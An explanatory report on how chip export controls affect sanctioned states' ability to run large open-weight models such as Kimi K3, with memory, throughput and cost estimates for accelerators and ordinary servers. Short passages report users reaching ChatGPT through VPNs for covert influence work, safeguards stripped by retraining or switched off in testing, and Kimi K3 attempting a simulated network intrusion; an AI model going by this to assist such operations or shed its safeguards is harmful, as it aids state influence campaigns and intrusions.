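# Chip export controls and sanctioned states' use of large open-weight AI models

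## Why downloaded weights still need chips

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters are published for anyone to download and run. Governments can't recall the files once they are online, but they can restrict access to the hardware. The largest models run on specialised chips. American companies design most of the best ones, and since October 2022 the United States has tightly limited their sale to China. Russia, Iran and North Korea also face chip restrictions, as part of much wider sanctions. All four states can therefore download some of the strongest AI models for free but may still lack the machines to run them.

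It is hard to say whether chip controls determine what these states can do with a model, because "using" one can mean anything from one analyst querying it on a single machine to a ministry processing millions of documents a day.

### Open weights and hosted models

A language model consists mostly of numbers called parameters, or weights. Training sets their values, which together determine what text the model produces in response to a given input. Models process and produce text as tokens, which are often short words or parts of words.

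Most of the strongest commercial models stay on their developers' computers. Customers send questions over the network, through an app or an application programming interface (API), and get answers back without ever holding the weights. With an open-weight model, customers can download the weights and run the model on their own hardware, known as self-hosting, without using the developer's service.

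The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) stresses that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has saved the files can keep, share or modify them, and the developer cannot force them to update. Safeguards are also easier to remove than on a hosted model, because users can retrain the model to drop them.

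A state that downloads open weights gets a model close to the best available. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the leading open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. That autumn the programmer Simon Willison reported on his weblog that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 58 for the top closed model. The gap can be wider on particular tasks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a joint British and American government test in which Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated network intrusion, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. But the testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get that level of performance from them. Kimi K3's own safeguards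 did not stop it from attempting the intrusion.

### Why a state would host its own model

A developer that runs the model can block users. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) reported that from 9 July 2024 OpenAI would block API traffic from countries it does not support, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. OpenAI's list of supported countries already excluded these states, but the company began enforcing it more strictly.

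Users can get around such a ban with VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from, but a government office that uses a foreign service exposes its plans to the company that runs it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of users, probably in China, who reached ChatGPT through VPNs. OpenAI could read what they had typed and uploaded, including a work report on how to set up social media accounts that escape detection. Its models refused a request for personal attacks on a Chinese dissident. The company then banned the users and published a description of what they had been doing.

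Self-hosting removes that exposure, and some Chinese officials seem to have recognized this. In February 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* described a user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The same user also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign went ahead anyway as part of a wider effort with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally deployed AI models, especially Chinese ones. This account rests on OpenAI's reading of one user's files, and OpenAI admits that it cannot tell why the operators it caught in June chose an American model over a Chinese one.

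Governments can also order a company to cut off service. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls, directed the developer Anthropic to suspend every foreign national's access to its two newest models. Anthropic announced in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would disable both models for all customers, Americans included, and later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Access returned on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls. The order could not have disabled a model already saved on a customer's own machines.

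A state that runs a downloaded model on its own hardware still depends on the developer for newer versions, because the weights do not improve after the download. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that China could restrict what its firms release in future. If it did, a state that had treated Chinese models as insurance against US restrictions would keep the models it had but slowly fall behind.

### What the chips do

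In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition to keep it from its adversaries. The controls failed because the code spread at almost no cost, and Washington had largely dismantled them by 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski see the same problem in open weights. Model weights can also be copied at almost no cost, but the largest open-weight models are too big to run on nearly all desktop computers, while an encryption program runs on any of them.

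Inference, or running a trained model to produce output, is mostly multiplication. An accelerator, such as an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) or a Huawei Ascend, is a chip built to do enormous numbers of these multiplications at once. But arithmetic rarely limits its speed. To write one token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, and it has to fetch them again for the next token. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, call this stage inherently memory bound. When reading the user's prompt, by contrast, the chip can process all the tokens together, so it does much more arithmetic per fetch.

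For one user at a time, a rough rule follows:

tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver each second, limits how fast a chip can generate text for a single user. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) estimates this speed by dividing the bandwidth by the amount of data read for each token. Its example is a model with 70 billion parameters, which in compressed form reads about 38 gigabytes (GB) per token. An Apple laptop chip with a bandwidth of 400 GB a second would generate 10 or 11 tokens a second, quick enough for one person in conversation. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre accelerator with a bandwidth of 3,350 GB a second, would generate about 90. *MLSYSIM* (2026) also finds that bandwidth limits speed. In its model of a smaller system with a single user, 10 per cent more bandwidth cut the delay per token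 by 8.8 per cent, while 10 per cent more computing speed had no effect.

This is why the leading accelerators carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that share a package with the processor. According to Ma and Patterson, one stack of the newest generation holds 48 GB and delivers 1,638 GB a second. An ordinary server memory module holds 64 GB but delivers only 51 GB a second. HBM is also scarce. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, cite an International Energy Agency forecast that a shortage that began in 2025 will last at least until the end of 2027.

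When a chip serves many users, it can fetch a weight once and apply it to dozens of conversations, so arithmetic speed begins to matter. Spare memory matters too, because each conversation needs its own working record of the text so far. For Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, Patel and Singh calculate that this record would take 42.9 GB for one conversation of 128,000 tokens, on top of 140 GB for the weights.

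### Fitting a large model into memory

A model's weights must fit in the accelerators' memory before the chips' speed matters. If they don't fit, the machine must keep some of the weights in slower memory and wait for them to load, or it cannot run the model at all. The leading models have been too large for any single chip for some time, so operators split each one across several accelerators, which constantly exchange intermediate results. A copy of the model is one complete running instance together with the accelerators that hold it. Memory capacity determines the minimum number of accelerators each copy needs.

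Many of the largest open models have a mixture-of-experts design, which widens the gap between having a model's weights and being able to run it. The developer divides much of the network into blocks called experts (DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, has 256), and the model sends each token through only a few of them. Mixtral 8×7B, an early open model of this kind, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion, called active parameters, to process each token. At two bytes per parameter, it reads about 26 GB for each token but must keep 93 GB in memory because the next token may need any of the experts.

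The mixture-of-experts design makes a model faster to run but doesn't reduce the memory it needs. A developer can add experts to improve quality with only modestly more computing, but whoever runs the model needs enough memory for all of them. *DAK* (2026) puts the weights of a 671-billion-parameter model, the size of DeepSeek-V3, at 1.34 terabytes in the common 16-bit format. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. For a state short of HBM, the total parameter count is the first number to check, even when the developer advertises the much smaller active count.

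Quantization saves space by storing each parameter with fewer bits, with some loss of quality. Going from 16 bits to four takes a 70-billion-parameter model from 140 GB to the 38 GB in the example above. The model also runs faster because the chip has fewer bytes to read. Patel and Singh describe methods that reach three or four bits with minimal loss of accuracy. One of them can compress a 175-billion-parameter model in a few GPU-hours, so a user who has the weights needs no help from the developer. But quantization can only shrink a 16-bit model to about a quarter of its size, perhaps a little less, so a very large model remains large.

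### Running, adapting and training

Training a leading model from scratch takes far more computing power. Bengio and colleagues describe a first stage that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, and they put the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars. An open release gives away the trained model. For a state with few chips, most of the attraction is that somebody else has already done the training.

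Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model to change its language, knowledge or behaviour, needs far less data and time than the original training but more memory than running the model. Besides the weights, the machines must store a correction for every parameter they adjust, usually some running averages of earlier corrections, and the intermediate results of each layer. Less demanding methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of added ones. Fine-tuning also processes many tokens at once, as a model does when reading a prompt, so it makes fuller use of a chip's arithmetic speed than generating text one token at a time.

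### The states and the questions

China makes most of the leading open-weight models and is also the main target of the chip controls. Woodward and Rogoyski write that American companies such as Meta pioneered the field but Chinese ones such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead it. American companies still make open models, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that Nvidia is rapidly expanding its own family. Because Chinese firms develop open-weight models, they need chips to train new ones as well as to run existing ones.

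Russia, Iran and North Korea mostly download models made elsewhere, and the sanctions on them cover banking and trade as well as chips. They also have little computing power to start with. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China together control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, so these three share the remaining tenth with the rest of the world.

A state can also run downloaded weights through remote access, which means using accelerators in another country over a network, usually by renting them. Rented accelerators work just as well as owned ones, but their owner can end the rental, so the state again depends on a foreign company.

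Each state raises three separate questions: whether it can load the model, whether it can run the model at the volume it wants, and whether it can adapt the model.

Loading a model requires only enough memory for one copy. The volume of output depends on how many copies a state can run and how fast each one works, and the volume a state needs varies enormously with the purpose. The laptop in the earlier example, writing 10 tokens a second around the clock, would produce 864,000 tokens a day. At 50 tokens each, that is about 17,000 social media comments, which might be enough for a propaganda office. Serving an entire civil service, or running a fleet of AI agents that write software and hunt for security flaws day and night, could take thousands of times as many tokens. Reasoning models add to the demand because, as Ma and Patterson note, they generate a long sequence of "thoughts" before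 each answer. Adapting a model through fine-tuning takes additional memory and computing speed. It also takes suitable data and people who know how to do it, neither of which chip controls restrict.

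## Kimi K3: the hardware needed to run a very large open model

Kimi K3 is a demanding test case for chip controls because anyone can download it, but few machines have enough memory to hold it. Moonshot opened the model to paying customers on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. The model card, which Dell's *Kimi K3* reproduces, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token, and a context window (the longest text the model can handle at once) of about a million tokens. In Moonshot's own benchmark table, K3 mostly scores within a few points of the best American models of that month.

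Moonshot released the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November, but the hardware figures hardly change. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more training. It still has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT Home. The only structural change that affects hardware is in attention, the part of a model that draws on earlier text. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* explains that 24 of the 93 layers now use at most 2,048 selected positions instead of the whole text. This reduces computation on long documents but doesn't free the memory that earlier tokens occupy, because the model may select any of them at the next step.

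### Inside the 1.56-terabyte download

At 4 bits each, 2.8 trillion parameters would take 1.4 terabytes, but the K3 download is 1.56 terabytes. AMD (2026) lists the size of each type of weight in a guide to running K3 on its accelerators. About half of the gap comes from parts of the model that Moonshot left at 16 bits, and the rest comes from the 4-bit parts, which take 4.25 bits per parameter.

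| Part of the model | Size | Bits per parameter | Read for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts (896 per layer, 16 used) | 1,446 GB | 4.25 | 26 GB |
| Everything else | 114 GB | 16 | 111 GB |
| Total | 1,561 GB | | 137 GB |

The extra quarter of a bit comes from a scaling factor that the storage format attaches to every group of 32 parameters. "Everything else" covers the attention layers, two shared experts per layer that process every token, and some smaller parts. *Kimi K3*, a reference page on the model by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, confirms that Moonshot excluded the attention layers and shared experts from 4-bit storage. The last column is calculated from AMD's sizes, given that the model reads 16 of every 896 routed experts and all of the rest except about 3 GB for images and vocabulary lookup.

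K3's 16-bit parts hold 2 per cent of its parameters but account for about 80 per cent of the data read to generate one token for one user. Assuming 4 bits for all 104 billion active parameters would give 52 GB per token and overestimate the model's speed more than twofold.

The K3 download is already compressed, so it includes most of the saving that quantization can offer. Moonshot trained the model to work with 4-bit expert weights. At 16 bits throughout, it would take up about 5.6 terabytes.

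### Fitting one copy

The memory for a running copy has three parts:

memory ≈ parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 + cache per user × users + overhead

The cache is the working record of each conversation. Overhead includes space for intermediate results, data moving between chips, and weights duplicated across chips. When eight chips share K3, the software cuts most of the weights into eight slices, but every chip keeps a full copy of some of the smaller ones. AMD calculates that each chip therefore has to hold 205 GB of weights, compared with 195 GB for an exact eighth of the file.

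Eight chips with 192 GB each, the size of Nvidia's B200, cannot hold the model. Even with no duplication, their combined 1,536 GB is 25 GB less than the weights alone require. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that testers had to split the model across two eight-chip B200 servers because it did not fit on one.

Eight chips with 288 GB of memory each, such as Nvidia's B300 or AMD's MI355X, can hold a copy of K3. The weights leave about 83 GB free on each chip. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, still describes K3 as barely fitting on a B300 server, because the cache and overhead must share the remaining memory.

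Moonshot designed K3 to keep the cache small. In 69 of its 93 layers, the model compresses everything it has read into a summary of fixed size, and only the other 24 keep a record that grows with the text. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), from the group that develops SGLang, vLLM's main open-source rival, puts the fixed part at about 54 megabytes per conversation on each of eight chips and the growing part at about 27 kilobytes per token. A conversation of 128,000 tokens takes about 3.5 GB on each chip, or about 28 GB across all eight, while the much smaller Llama 3 70B needs 42.9 GB in total for the same length. LMSYS calculates that if all 93 layers kept a growing record, a million-token text would need about 105 GB on one chip, more than an eight-chip server has free.

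Older chips work too, in larger numbers. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, the program's deployment guide, gives a configuration for each type:

| Accelerator | Memory per chip | Chips for one copy | Total memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 or AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 8 | 2,304 GB |
| Nvidia B200 | 192 GB | 16 | 3,072 GB |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 16 | 2,256 GB |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 32 | 2,560 GB |

The guide also has a recipe for 32 of Huawei's Ascend A3 cards. The H100 row matters most for export controls because that chip dates from 2022. vLLM's launch post does not include the H100 in its minimum hardware, but the cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 of them on 28 July, the day after the release. The model was answering requests, with the full million-token window, eleven minutes after the software started. A state with four H100 servers can therefore load K3. A state with fewer accelerators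 can keep part of the weights in ordinary memory, but the model will run much more slowly.

LMSYS has also fine-tuned K3 using a less demanding method, which trains only weights added to the model. A 12-hour run raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 43 to 77 per cent.

### How the floor has risen

Kimi K3 needs two H200 or B200 servers, twice as many as Moonshot's previous generation. Kimi K2.6 has one trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* lists a server with eight H200s for its 4-bit version. NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide for Kimi K2 Thinking on TensorRT LLM* describes running that model, from the same generation as K2.6, on a single B200 server.

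Kimi K3 needs more memory than K2 Thinking only because it is larger. K2 Thinking already stored its experts at 4 bits (InfoQ, 2025), so the two generations are compressed to about the same degree, and better compression will not reverse the increase. If the next generation grows by the same factor, to about eight trillion parameters, one copy at 4 bits will need more than 4 terabytes of memory, or at least two B300 servers.

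A ministry with one B200 server can't load K3, but it can keep using the older K2.6 for as long as the server works. K2.6 also needs less than a third as much arithmetic per token, since it has 32 billion active parameters to K3's 104 billion. Chip controls that limit a state to one server therefore leave it with a weaker model, and the state falls further behind as new releases become too large for that server.

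### Writing for one user

To write a token, the chips must fetch 137 GB of weights. AMD rates the MI355X at 8 terabytes a second, and Nvidia's B300 has the same rating, so eight chips together deliver 64 terabytes a second. Dividing one by the other gives the limit for a single user:

64,000 GB per second ÷ 137 GB per token ≈ 470 tokens per second

In practice vLLM measured 111 tokens a second on eight GB300s, a version of the B300. Part of the shortfall arises because every chip keeps a full copy of some weights. In AMD's layout each chip reads about 27 GB per token instead of the 17 GB it would read with an even split, which lowers the limit to roughly 290 tokens a second. Much of the rest comes from waiting, because the chips have to exchange results in each of the 93 layers before starting the next. Adding chips doesn't shorten those pauses, and when vLLM doubled the number of chips to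 16, the speed rose only to 118 tokens a second.

Better software can partly make up for weaker hardware. LMSYS started at 44 tokens a second and reached 113 on launch day, on the same hardware, by rewriting the software that runs the model. The largest gain came from faster communication between chips. vLLM and SGLang are both open source, so a sanctioned state can download these improvements just as it can download the weights.

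Speculative decoding roughly triples the speed again. A small draft model predicts the next several tokens and K3 checks them all in one pass, so reading the weights once can yield several tokens. vLLM reached 370 tokens a second this way on 16 chips. The gain depends on how predictable the text is. K3 generated about 4.7 tokens per pass on code and 2.6 on creative writing.

A single analyst needs far lower speeds than these, so any hardware that holds K3 in accelerator memory is likely to be fast enough.

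### Writing for many users

A server that writes for one person at a time wastes nearly all of its arithmetic. Serving many people at once puts that arithmetic to use, but the benefit builds up slowly in a mixture-of-experts model, because different tokens use different experts. If each token picks its 16 experts independently and evenly, 64 simultaneous users will together need about 68 per cent of all the experts at each step, and 256 users will need 99 per cent. The same division as before then gives these upper limits for eight chips:

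| Simultaneous users | Data read per step | Data read per token | Limit per user | Limit for all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 137 GB | 137 GB | 470 tokens/s | 470 tokens/s |
| 8 | 305 GB | 38 GB | 210 tokens/s | 1,700 tokens/s |
| 64 | 1,100 GB | 17 GB | 58 tokens/s | 3,700 tokens/s |
| 256 | 1,540 GB | 6 GB | 41 tokens/s | 10,600 tokens/s |

Serving many users at once raises total output more than twentyfold but cuts each user's speed to about a tenth. The calculation leaves out the cache, computation and communication between chips, so real totals on eight chips are lower. Larger installations produce more per chip. vLLM reports more than 2,000 tokens a second per chip in its highest-volume configurations, compared with 14 (111 divided by eight) for a single user.

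Cache memory limits how many users can share one copy of the model, and the limit depends heavily on how much text each user's requests contain. In SGLang's tests, a B300 server could admit 101 requests at a time when each was about 9,000 tokens long. SemiAnalysis replayed recorded sessions of a coding agent, in which the median request carried 142,000 tokens of earlier text. The same kind of server had room for 3.25 million tokens of cache, and throughput stopped rising once more than eight sessions ran at the same time, because the server kept discarding text it had already processed and had to process it again.

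By these figures, a single server could handle a hundred officials asking short questions, but a thousand coding agents would need about 125 servers. Operators can fit more conversations on each server by moving idle ones into ordinary memory or by splitting the cache among the chips. LMSYS estimates that splitting the cache lets eight chips hold nearly eight times as much text, since each chip otherwise keeps its own copy.

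### Why Moonshot recommends 64 chips

According to SemiAnalysis' reference page, Moonshot recommends running K3 on "supernodes", groups of 64 or more accelerators with links fast enough to work as one machine. Nvidia's recipes list 16 to 32 chips, depending on the chip type and on whether separate machines handle reading the prompt and writing the response. Both figures are well above the minimum of eight because using more chips lowers the cost per token.

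When 64 chips share one set of experts, each holds a sixty-fourth of them, or 23 GB. Even if every chip also keeps a full set of the other weights, the weights take up about 136 GB per chip, compared with 205 GB in the eight-chip layout. That leaves about 150 GB of each chip's 288 GB free for conversations, up from 83 GB. The experts also serve the users of all 64 chips at once, so each time a chip reads an expert's weights from memory, it can apply them to more tokens. SGLang reports about 3,000 tokens a second per chip from a 64-chip test of this kind.

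The performance of this arrangement depends on the links between the chips. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated K3 on 192 combinations of network and software settings and found that communication took up 89 per cent of the running time on average. The fastest combination finished in 0.23 seconds and the slowest in 3.55 seconds. The simulation included so many poor networks that it is a weak guide to a well-built installation, but a fifteenfold difference is large. Sixty-four chips that a state has acquired in small lots and joined with ordinary network equipment will produce much less output than 64 in a purpose-built rack. They can still load the model, and they could also run eight separate copies of it, one per server, which would need fast links only within each server.

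### A ministry with ten million documents a day

Suppose a ministry wants K3 to read 10 million documents a day, such as letters, intercepted messages or social media threads, with an average of 2,000 tokens each. Arithmetic speed, rather than bandwidth, mostly limits reading. Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so:

10 million documents × 2,000 tokens = 2 × 10¹⁰ tokens a day

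2 × 10¹⁰ tokens × 2 × 104 billion = 4.2 × 10²¹ operations a day

4.2 × 10²¹ ÷ 86,400 seconds = 4.8 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

If a B300-class chip has a peak speed of 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and reaches 40 per cent of that in practice, the ministry needs about 24 chips, or three servers. Attention adds only about 1 per cent to the arithmetic for documents this short.

The chip figure is reasonable but slightly high. AMD lists the MI355X's peak as 10.1 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 4 bits. K3 multiplies its 4-bit weights by 8-bit values, which chips generally do at half that rate, giving the 5 × 10¹⁵ figure. But half of the active parameters are 16-bit, and these run at about half that speed. The combined peak is therefore closer to 3.3 × 10¹⁵, and the assumed output would be about 60 per cent of that.

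Measured speeds suggest that the ministry would need more than 24 chips. With only 24, each would have to read about 9,600 tokens a second. The best result in SGLang's guide is 4,550 per chip, on 16 of Nvidia's GB200s with somewhat longer texts. That is 19 per cent of 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and at that speed the ministry would need 51 chips. Dividing the model in a less suitable way on the same hardware gave only 1,652 tokens a second per chip, which would raise the requirement to 140. Better software may bring the number closer to 24. vLLM (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model read 22,476 tokens a second per chip on the B300 generation in February 2026. That model has 37 billion active parameters, so it used about a third of 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At the same efficiency, K3 would need 29 chips.

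The estimate so far covers only reading the documents, but the ministry also wants an answer about each one. K3 always writes some reasoning before it answers, even at its lowest setting. If the reasoning and answer total 200 tokens per document, the ministry needs another 12 chips, at 2,000 tokens a second per chip. The number of tokens rises by only a tenth, but writing is much slower than reading. If the reasoning and answer total 1,000 tokens, the ministry needs another 58 chips instead of 12. Both numbers could be too low, because throughput totals like vLLM's sometimes count tokens read as well as tokens written.

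| Assumptions | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| Reading only, at 40% of peak | 24 |
| The same, with all the work done in eight hours | 72 |
| The same, over 24 hours, with Kimi K2.6 | 7 |
| Reading only, at SGLang's measured speed | 51 |
| Measured speed, plus 200 tokens of output per document | 62 |
| Measured speed, plus 1,000 tokens of output per document | 109 |

K3 would thus plausibly need between three and about fourteen servers. Telling the model to keep its reasoning short can save hardware, since cutting the output from 1,000 tokens per document to 200 lowers the requirement from 109 chips to 62. For simple sorting, the ministry would probably do better with a smaller model.

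At low volumes, memory determines the minimum number of chips. A ministry with a million documents a day needs the computing power of only two or three chips to read them, but it needs eight to hold the model. Those eight could read between 1.6 and 3.3 million documents a day, depending on which of the two reading speeds they reach. A state that can get a single B300 server can therefore load K3 and also process a considerable number of documents.

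### What the hardware costs

Kimi K3 needs four servers with eight H100 chips each. In July 2026, Hyperstack charged $64 an hour to rent 32 H100s, which comes to about $560,000 a year, or about $140,000 per server.

The H100 has no 4-bit or mixed-precision arithmetic suited to K3, so SGLang runs the calculations at 16 bits, where the chip's peak is about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent of that peak, the ministry would need 120 H100s for reading alone. Rounding up to four full copies of the model brings the total to 128 chips, at about $6,100 a day. Moonshot's list price for its hosted service is $3 per million tokens read, or $60,000 a day for the same documents. The hosted service would be cheaper only if the H100s ran below about 4 per cent of their peak speed.

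These prices are for customers who can rent openly, and a sanctioned buyer will pay more. Most governments could afford sixteen servers of 2022-era chips even at several times the price, so the ministry's main difficulty would be obtaining them.

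## Running large models on ordinary processors and gaming cards

A state that cannot get accelerators can instead keep most of a model in ordinary server memory. In *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran the original Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, on a server with two standard processors, two gaming cards and no high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The server generated 22.4 tokens a second, fast enough for a conversation. If hardware like this is good enough, chip controls do not prevent sanctioned states from running large models.

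### How a processor and a graphics card share the work

The method depends on the mixture-of-experts design. Kimi K3 has 1,446 GB of routed experts but uses only 26 GB of them for each token. An older two-processor server can read that much in less than a tenth of a second, while reading all the routed experts would take more than three seconds. The other 114 GB of the model can go on graphics cards.

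In each layer, the graphics card computes the attention and selects the experts. It then sends the processor the token's current state, which is only a few thousand numbers. The processor reads the chosen experts from its own memory, does their calculations and sends back a result of similar size, so the expert weights never cross the slow link between processor and card. When Wang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model the size of DeepSeek-V3, each layer took about 0.35 milliseconds on the card and 0.45 milliseconds on the processor. Over 61 layers, that adds up to about 50 milliseconds per token, or 20 tokens a second.

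Processing a long prompt needs a different method, because its tokens together use nearly all the experts and the processor is too slow for that much arithmetic. Wang and colleagues copy a few experts' weights at a time to the cards and apply each expert to thousands of tokens. Two RTX 5090s, Nvidia's top gaming card, process about 1,800 tokens a second this way. Short prompts gain little because copying the weights takes just as long.

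Software that splits models between processor and card is free and still improving. LMSYS's *Accelerating Hybrid Inference in SGLang with KTransformers CPU Kernels* (2025) describes how to combine SGLang with KTransformers, an open-source program that does this. *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026) presents a system that decides during each run whether to compute an expert on the processor or copy it to the card.

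### Measured speeds

Most other measurements come from enthusiasts testing their own machines. *Why DeepSeek-V3.2 Appears Slower Than Kimi-K2.5* gives a speed for a single-processor server, and a companion post, *Why EPYC 9175F's 512MB L3 Cache Accelerates MoE Inference*, gives the quantization. oMLX's *Kimi-K2.6DQ3_K_M-q8* is a benchmark entry for a Mac Studio, an Apple desktop computer whose processor and graphics share one large memory. Two users posted speeds on the page for Unsloth's *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, a set of compressed versions of K3. Daily News' *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second* summarizes another user's post. DDR4 and DDR5 are the two most recent generations of ordinary server memory.

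| Machine | Model and quantization | Tokens per second | Tokens per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two EPYC 9355s, 1.15 TB DDR5, two RTX 5090s | Kimi K2, original 8-bit | 22.4 | 1.9 million | Wang and colleagues |
| Mac Studio M3 Ultra, 512 GB | Kimi K2.6, 3-bit | 20.8 | 1.8 million | oMLX |
| One EPYC 9175F | Kimi K2.5, 4-bit | 10–13 | 0.9–1.1 million | *Why DeepSeek-V3.2 Appears Slower* |
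| Old server, 768 GB DDR4, Tesla T4 | Kimi K2.7 Code, 2-bit | 2.5 | 216,000 | User on Unsloth's page |
| Threadripper 9995WX, 1 TB DDR5, RTX Pro 6000 | Kimi K3, not stated | 6.1 | 524,000 | User on Unsloth's page |
| 768 GB DDR5, two RTX 5090s | Kimi K3, 2-bit | about 4 | 350,000 | Daily News |

The daily figures assume that the machine generates text for one user around the clock. Neither K3 machine has enough memory for the full 1.56 terabytes, so both presumably ran compressed versions. Stronger graphics hardware helps little while the experts stay in ordinary memory. In *Kimi K3 GGUF*, qtum ran the rest of the model on eight H100s and still got only 6.8 and 11.5 tokens a second from two heavily compressed versions.

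Even a laptop can technically run K3. SQLite Cloud's *Waste engine* stores its experts on a MacBook Pro's internal drive and fetches about 17 GB of them for each token. It generates one token every three seconds, or about 28,000 a day.

### The limit for an older server

A server with two processors of the DDR4 generation has 16 memory channels, each delivering 25.6 GB a second, for a total of about 410 GB a second. For K3, the limit depends on how much of the model the graphics cards hold:

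everything in server memory: 410 ÷ 137 ≈ 3 tokens per second, or 260,000 a day

only the routed experts in server memory: 410 ÷ 26 ≈ 16 tokens per second, or 1.4 million a day

The second figure leaves out the time the graphics cards need for their share of the work. The Threadripper workstation in the table is a useful comparison because its eight DDR5 channels also deliver 410 GB a second. It reached 6.1 tokens a second with a compressed model, so an older server running the full K3 would probably be slower. Wang and colleagues expect the speed of the smaller Kimi K2 to fall roughly in line with memory bandwidth. Their figure of 22.4 tokens a second at 1,228 GB a second would drop to about 7.5 tokens a second on the older server, or 650,000 tokens a day.

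A widely discussed Hugging Face post, *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, proposed such a server for $6,230 to $9,150 and predicted 3 to 6 tokens a second. Its author had not built it, and assumed the model had 50 billion active parameters when it has 104 billion. At 16 bits, the parts of the model meant for the graphics cards would not fit on the two 32 GB cards in the plan. Other users disputed the prices, and one put a 128 GB DDR4 module at about $1,800, which would bring the memory alone to more than $20,000, still much less than accelerators would cost.

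Serving more users at once hardly raises the limit on total output. On accelerators, the first few extra users add a lot of output, mostly because they share the weights that every token uses. In the split arrangement, those weights are on the graphics cards, and the server memory holds only the experts, which users mostly do not share. Eight users need about 194 GB of experts per step, compared with 26 GB for one, so the total limit rises only from 16 to 17 tokens a second. With 256 users it would reach about 73, but each user would wait more than three seconds per token.

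Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with DeepSeek-R1. Two simultaneous requests raised total output by 56 per cent, because the card could work on one while the processor worked on the other. Six requests raised it by only 61 per cent.

### What heavy quantization costs

Unsloth tested its compressed versions of K3 by checking how often their most likely next token matched the full model's. The 861 GB version matched 90 per cent of the time, the 711 GB version 84 per cent and the 594 GB version 79 per cent. A mismatch is not always a mistake, since several tokens may work equally well, but an error early in K3's reasoning can make the later steps wrong too.

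Standard tests show smaller losses. vcruz305's *Kimi K3 GGUF* compresses K3 to 330 GB, about a fifth of its original size. The score fell from 85 to 79.5 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 96 to 92.5 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition. It did not change on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. These are the uploader's own results, and none covers long agent tasks, where small errors have the most time to build up.

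The result also depends on who compresses the model. In Unsloth's tests, another user's 619 GB version had a perplexity of 54.6, compared with 2.6 for Unsloth's own smaller file. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a sample text, so lower is better.

A ready-made compressed model may also be worse in Russian, Persian or Korean than its English scores suggest. Whoever compresses a model runs sample text through it to decide which weights need the most precision. qtum used a sample with 35 per cent code, 30 per cent English and 25 per cent Chinese, and warns that compression quietly degrades whatever the sample underrepresents. The process took qtum about 14 hours. Russia, Iran or North Korea could repeat it with its own text, but would need a machine that can run the full model.

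Heavily compressing a large model is often a worse choice than running a smaller one at full precision. According to Unsloth, Kimi K2.6 takes 610 GB at full precision, about the same as K3 at its lowest quality.

### Linking gaming cards and desktop machines

Storing K3's weights alone would take 49 RTX 5090 gaming cards, at 32 GB each. These cards exchange data through a server's ordinary expansion slots, often with no direct path from one card to another. Wang and colleagues found that, with only two cards, exchanging expert data took about 31 per cent of the time spent on each layer until they redesigned the exchange. Most builders therefore leave the experts in server memory. In *6 tokens / seconds Epyc 7532 512 Go ram 7 RTX 3090*, martossien did this with a 4-bit DeepSeek-R1 and got 6 tokens a second, even with seven gaming cards.

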